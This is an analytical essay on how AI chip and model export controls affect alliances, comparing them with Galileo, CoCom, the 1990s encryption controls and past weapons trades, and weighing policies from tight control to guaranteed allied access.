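Europe has faced a similar problem before. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system, GPS, less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. In 2002 European governments agreed to develop their own system, Galileo. They also hoped for industrial benefits, but Woodward and Rogoyski think the possibility of denial alone was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou.

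In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO's defence ministers to object that one of Galileo's signals might overlap with a new military GPS signal, so that American forces could not jam Galileo without harming GPS. In 2004 Europe agreed to change the signal, and both sides promised to make their civilian signals work together. Galileo began service in December 2016, which gave Europe a second supplier (level 1). No country had left NATO over it.

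Britain then had the same experience with its European partners. After it voted to leave the European Union, the EU shut it out of Galileo's secure military signal and related sensitive work. Britain, which also stayed in NATO, considered building its own system at a cost of billions of pounds but gave up the idea in 2020.

The comparison supports the view that allies respond to possible denial by duplicating the technology, not by changing sides. But duplicating frontier AI will be harder. Europe took 14 years from decision to service, and it could afford to because a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of leading AI models at a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. A government that started now and finished in three years would find that the cost of matching the leaders had risen by a factor of between

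2³ = 8 and 3.5³ ≈ 43

Europe also needed only a system about as good as GPS, and GPS improved slowly. An ally might settle for an AI model a year or two behind the best, which would be good enough for many purposes, though perhaps not for defending its networks against an attacker with the best one.

### China's own controls

An ally that turns to China for AI also depends on the Chinese government. In August 2026 Compliance Week, a trade publication, argued that Beijing could control the release of AI models with only a few additions to rules it had published in 2023. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters.

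The draft is nearly the opposite of the American order. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). Foreigners could therefore keep using Chinese models hosted in China, the kind of access that Washington cut off in June. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

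Countries that use Chinese open-weight models as insurance can keep the copies they already have, but they may not get the next generation. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing might change its mind about open releases if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

### Pacts and clubs around AI

Governments have made several international arrangements around AI, but none of those below contains a promise to defend anyone.

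| Arrangement | What it involves | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines, 2023 | Each government restricts its own sales to China | 2 |
| American chip approvals for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Large sales, with security and reporting conditions | 1 |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | An American-led declaration on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals | 2 at most |
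| G7 "trusted partners" scheme, June 2026 | Leaders discussed access to American models for countries or companies | None yet, 2 if it takes effect |
| Franco-German forum, relaunched June 2026 | A survey of critical digital dependencies and local alternatives | None yet |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing of AI "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

The Saudi case comes closest to linking AI with defence. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership and a defence agreement during the same visit to Washington in November 2025. But the two countries had been friendly long before the chips or the F-35s that Trump promised during the visit, so neither is likely to have produced the defence agreement.

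Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call, but the United States and China did not (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The call covers safety rather than supply, and it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June.

Pax Silica looks more like a bloc. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the early members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Most of the early members were already American allies or close partners, so the group largely followed existing alignments. India is the most interesting addition because it has no defence pact with Washington and still buys more arms from Russia than from any other country. But joining imposed few duties and didn't guarantee members chips. In November 2026 the United States added Singapore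 to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips.

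## What the record implies for controlling AI exports

Several allies disliked how the United States controlled AI exports between 2022 and 2026, but none threatened to leave an alliance over it. A government still has to consider its allies when it controls AI, because they can stop helping without leaving. American controls on chipmaking, for example, would hardly work if the Netherlands and Japan sold China the machines. The choice of policy therefore matters mostly at level 2, the terms on which allies work together.

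Four policies are under discussion. A government can restrict exports of chips and models and have its allies help enforce the limits. It can sell them widely so that buyers come to depend on it. It can guarantee its allies access and pool capability with them. Or it can assume that controls on software will fail and plan accordingly.

### AI beside the four weapons

The record of ships, aircraft, bombs and drones applies to AI only to the extent that AI resembles them. Chips and models have separate rows in the table because suppliers control them in very different ways.

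| | Cost | Suppliers | Can the supplier take it back? | Substitutes | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | About £1.8 million for the first | A few countries, mainly Britain for export | Only before delivery | Submarines and torpedo boats, near the coast | None |
| Jet fighter | Often $100 million or more | A handful of countries | Slowly, by withholding parts | Another country's fighter | Very little |
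| Nuclear weapon | A national programme costing billions | Nobody sells them | Shared bombs stay in the owner's custody | An ally's promise of protection | None for bombs, a lot for reactors |
| Armed drone | From tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions | Very few at first, many now | Hardly at all for cheap ones | Easy to find | A lot for small drones |
| AI chip | Tens of thousands of dollars each | A few designers and even fewer factories | No, but it can stop the next delivery | Chinese chips, in smaller numbers | Most of its use |
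| Hosted frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars to train, very little per question | A few American and Chinese firms | Within hours | Open-weight models that trail the best | Most of its use |

Buying chips in quantity is expensive. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

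An AI chip is most like a fighter jet, because the buyer keeps what has been delivered but needs the seller again for the next generation. A hosted model is closer to an American nuclear bomb stored in Belgium, which the Belgian air force cannot use until Washington releases it. But Belgium has never needed the bomb, while a company that uses a hosted model to answer its customers needs it every day. Cutting off access could therefore hurt civilian businesses directly. Britain's seizure of two Ottoman dreadnoughts deprived the navy of ships but did not disrupt Ottoman shops.

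### Tight control, with allies as enforcers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and the recipient, inspectors would check that the recipient still had them, and allies would warn each other about suspicious shipments. These controls are mainly meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. For great powers, the proposal relies on deterrence. A state that seemed about to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and by bombing data centres if not.

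In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only countries with internationally certified AI rules could import the best chips, and that the United States, its allies and private companies would train the leading models together. His best argument is that AI chips have so few suppliers that a government wanting to control them would have far fewer other governments to persuade than it would for nuclear exports. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

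The two proposals are hard to combine. If rivals are likely to sabotage any bid for dominance, an ally that hosts the joint project's data centre makes itself a target and has reason to fear what Glenn Snyder called entrapment.

The closest precedent for joint control is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in January 1950. The United States and its allies, 15 countries by 1953, used it to limit what they sold to the Soviet bloc and China. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal body with no treaty and no way to punish anyone. Members agreed on lists of goods to embargo, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

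American money held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under American law, countries that sold embargoed goods to the East risked losing aid, though Washington never cut it off for that reason. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, then grew again to about 150. In 1977 the members approved 836 exceptions and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31.

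In November 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse to agree in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed, but Britain, Italy and Japan could still sell similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and pushed the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe mills. Western Europeans still resented the embargo in 1979, and many suspected that Washington had really been protecting its oil companies.

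CoCom recovered when the threat grew. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the members agreed to stop granting exceptions for exports to it, and in January 1982 they held their first ministerial meeting in 25 years. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* later found that nobody in the alliance seriously disputed the military danger of selling the Soviet Union leading Western technology. It credited this shared view with reviving CoCom during a recession and a bitter quarrel over a Siberian gas pipeline. According to the assessment, sales through third countries were the weakest point, and the control list was too long to enforce. Removing an item required unanimity, so one government could keep the others nominally enforcing a rule they no longer believed in.

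The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and CoCom closed in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with Russia as a member. Wassenaar's members agree on control lists and share information, but each government decides on its own exports and cannot veto anyone else's. The lists change only by consensus, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that Russia has been accused of single-handedly blocking updates. CoCom seems to have needed a shared enemy, something valuable that Washington could withhold, and most of the important suppliers as members. It ended when the enemy disappeared, as one would expect if alliances follow threats.

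Chips meet two of these conditions rather well. The suppliers are few and mostly in friendly countries, and Washington can withhold the chips themselves. But allies agree much less about China than they did about the Soviet Union. In 1979 French, West German and Japanese officials accepted controls on military goods and objected mainly to controls on goods with civilian uses. Nearly everything in AI has civilian uses. Controls aimed at terrorists should therefore last longer than a general effort to hold China back. Hendrycks and colleagues don't entirely separate these two aims, since their own example of smuggling is a shipment diverted from Singapore to China.

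They suggest that chips could check their own location by timing signals, and could need regular permission from the supplier to keep working. The location check is accurate only to tens or hundreds of kilometres, so it could not reliably show whether a chip was in Singapore or Malaysia. Requiring permission would be their most effective tool, but it might also alarm allies the most, because the supplier could switch off a delivered chip as easily as a hosted model. An ally that bought chips to protect itself against another June 2026 would lose that protection.

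Belfield says his case would be weaker if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to manage with much less of it or to spread training over many sites. A leading model from a country with few advanced chips would be good evidence of this. Growing sales to China through countries that had promised to stop them would be a worrying sign for anyone who counts on allied enforcement.

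### Selling widely

People who want the United States to sell AI widely can point to drones, since Chinese makers sold to many of the buyers that Washington refused. They can also point to fighter jets, since buyers seldom change supplier. If an ally's ministries and hospitals run on American chips and models, its engineers learn American tools, and its payments help fund the next generation of chips and models. A rival that arrives later has to persuade the ally to start again with a different system.

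China is more likely to fill gaps left by American export controls with models than with chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is also 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. A country that Washington refuses may wait a long time for large numbers of Chinese chips, but it can download a Chinese open-weight model today. The fear of losing customers to China is therefore a better reason to sell models freely than chips.

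AI chips make buyers more dependent on the seller than AI models do, and models face more competition. The Stimson Center lists four conditions that make an arms buyer dependent: a serious threat, little arms production of its own, few other suppliers, and a need for the seller's parts and training. Large buyers of AI chips meet most of these conditions, and much of their software is written for one maker's chips. A company that uses a hosted model can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code and testing the results.

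The record gives little reason to expect that a buyer's dependence will bring its supplier much influence. Egypt broke with the Soviet Union while flying Soviet aircraft, and Turkey bought Russian missiles while flying American aircraft. The Stimson Center also points out that people who give the usual warning about rivals expect China or Russia to gain reliable influence from arms sales, even though the United States has not.

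Sellers have done better when they asked for something specific before the sale. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. Bargaining of this kind would have worked even if the buyer could have walked away later. A harder test is whether the Emirates keep to the limits once they have the chips. If they and similar buyers let Chinese firms back in, supporters of selling widely should conclude that dependence gives sellers very little influence. Sceptics should reconsider if the limits hold for years, particularly through a dispute with Washington.

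A seller that makes its buyers dependent will also be tempted to coerce them. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." The Stimson Center argues that narrow conditions are less likely than broad suspensions to drive a buyer away. By that standard, the June order was about as badly designed as possible, because it covered every foreign user.

### Guaranteed access and pooled capability

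Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate access to AI much as they negotiate security of supply in energy and defence. The supplying government would publish its criteria for cutting off access, consult its allies before doing so, exempt them where possible and offer remedies. Even when it restricted public access to a model, allied cyber-security agencies and operators of power grids or hospitals would keep theirs. The allies would share data centres and keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback.

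NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave West Germany a say but no weapons, which suggests that a similar arrangement could work for AI. Washington could set one up with little effort by agreeing in advance on a list of allied institutions that keep access in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the safeguards on one of the withdrawn models, would be an obvious member. The list would also make the order easier to obey, because a company can check a short list much faster than the nationality of every user.

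Allies might not believe a promise of continued access and consultation. Discussing Galileo, Europe's answer to GPS, Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that a friendly supplier's assurances are never fully credible. They think the problem is worse with AI because the companies that own the models have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But a promise about AI is easier to check than a promise about nuclear war. An ally can see every month whether it still has access and whether anyone consulted it. It would learn whether Washington would risk New York to defend it only when it was too late to matter.

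Pooling would help allies to run models far more than to train the best ones. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, or 500,000 at most. Colossus 2 alone already has some 550,000. All of Europe's new sites together would therefore have fewer processors than one American data centre. Running a model takes much less. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, so one gigafactory could run

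100,000 / 64 ≈ 1,560 copies

each of which could serve many users. That would be a serious fallback for government and infrastructure.

Waltz's objection to pooled nuclear forces applies only partly to pooled data centres. Governments can share these more easily than nuclear deterrents because they don't have to agree on a suicidal decision. But they would still have to decide whose work comes first in a shortage. France and Germany could not agree on the simpler question of who should lead their joint fighter project.

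Cutting off an ally in breach of a signed guarantee would do great damage to this policy, probably more than cutting off an ally that had no guarantee. The policy's supporters should also worry if allies with guarantees spent as much on duplicate systems as allies without them. If Washington restricted a model in a real emergency and the listed allies kept access to it, that would be evidence against the view that such promises are worthless.

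### Encryption and the case that controls will fail

Under the encryption controls of the 1990s, American companies usually sold foreigners a weak version with keys 40 bits long, which allowed

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

possible keys. In 1995 a French computer scientist broke one message from the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying keys on about 120 workstations for eight days. Stronger programs were already circulating. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released his free program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. In 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Foreigners could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Software companies complained that they were losing sales for nothing, and the government eventually gave way.

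Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make a similar case about AI in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that AI has no special hardware or software that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. They consider limits based on computing power misleading, because developers have matched the performance of large models with much smaller ones. They also argue that keeping a model's weights secret doesn't help much, because an adversary can copy the model through distillation. They would control sensitive data instead, above all the personal information in training data.

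This argument holds for published weights, which anyone can copy as easily as PGP. It is less convincing when the weights are not published. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description and run it on any computer, but training a frontier model takes months and a great many chips, which governments can count. Distillation also needs chips, and the original model's developer may notice it.

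The companies are also more divided than they were over encryption. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open weights. The leading developers of closed models did not sign, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that two of them were lobbying for the opposite that week. The outcome matters to allies too. If Washington limited which Chinese models their companies could use, those companies would depend on Washington for both their main supply of models and their fallback.

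Even the encryption controls had some effect while they lasted, since many foreigners used the weak version for years. Woodward and Rogoyski write of export controls on models, "Even if restriction ultimately fails, it fails slowly". If the best closed models keep a steady lead over free-to-download models for a long time, people who expect controls to fail should reconsider. There would be little reason to restrict closed models if open ones matched the best of them at hacking within a few months of release.

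### How much time a control buys

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate a thousandfold fall takes

ln 1000 / ln 13 ≈ 6.91 / 2.56 ≈ 2.7 years

A task that costs $1 million at the end of 2026 would cost $1,000 by late 2029, but the pace depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold a year on a harder one. At those rates, the same thousandfold fall would take 2.2 years and 5.9 years, respectively.

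These are the costs of using a model. Training gets cheaper more slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Suppose that controls hold a country to 7 per cent of the leader's computing power, the ratio between Huawei's data centre and Colossus 2. It could train the equal of today's leading model after

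log₂(1 / 0.07) × 8 ≈ 3.8 × 8 ≈ 31 months

This assumes that the country learns the better methods as they appear and gets no more chips. It would catch up sooner with more chips, and later if the leading companies kept their methods secret.

A control on any one capability loses most of its value in a few years. The harm it does can last longer, as the resentment over the 1962 pipe embargo did. This favours controls that gain time for a specific task. If a new model is unusually good at finding security flaws, for example, a six-month delay lets defenders fix many of those flaws before attackers have a similar model. A permanent ban on the model would still annoy allies long after cheaper models could do the same work.

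Such controls should also have an end date. The National Academies panel proposed a "sunset" rule under which some of CoCom's controls would lapse at the next review unless the members agreed to keep them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a way to halt dangerous training runs altogether, raise a related worry about fixed limits on computing power in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. If the power needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a limit of 10²⁶ will no longer cover it. They suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly.

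The falling price is weak evidence about the newest models, because the price of a given score can start to fall only after some model has reached it. The cost of training a leading model at least doubles every year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 it ran at close to $40 billion a year. Few companies can afford this, so a government can reach all the makers of the newest models by sending a few letters.

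A government could use this to stay ahead indefinitely, by restricting each new model and releasing it when others catch up. Each restriction may not last long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Although each restriction would be temporary, allies would always be waiting for the latest model. They would probably accept this more readily if their wait were shorter than everyone else's.

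### Is AI enough like a weapon?

AI is a general-purpose technology, which may make weapons the wrong comparison. A better warship changes what a navy can do, whereas steam power changed which countries could build warships at all and made some of them much richer. In Walt's scheme, a new weapon mostly affects a state's offensive capability, but a technology like steam can change its overall power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to do this, because a country with more chips could have far more work done. If they are right, and if alliances follow threats, we should expect more realignment from AI than from dreadnoughts or drones. This is a good reason to doubt that we can learn much about the long run from four weapons. They are a better guide to the next few years, while AI is still one source of national power among many.

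Private ownership of the technology matters less, since private firms such as Vickers built dreadnoughts too. AI companies have a strong interest in keeping foreign customers connected, because they sell to far more people than Vickers did and earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But the American government overrode that interest in an afternoon in June 2026.

AI may also change faster than alliances can respond. CoCom's members argued for ten years about which computers to deny the Soviet Union, and in the mid-1980s they were reviewing their list on a four-year cycle. At Epoch AI's rate, the cost of a given AI capability falls in four years by a factor of

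13⁴ ≈ 29,000

so a list written at the start of the cycle would be useless by the end. The two-year cycle that the National Academies panel suggested would still allow a 169-fold fall. Allies that want joint controls on AI would have to let officials change the lists between meetings, much as NATO gave its commanders more authority in advance when its warning time shrank in 1978.

Speed does not clearly make realignment more likely. A government that loses access to a model for three weeks has no time to negotiate a new alliance, and little reason to once access returns. It would have both the time and a reason if one country kept a large lead for a decade and used it to grow its economy faster and strengthen its armed forces.
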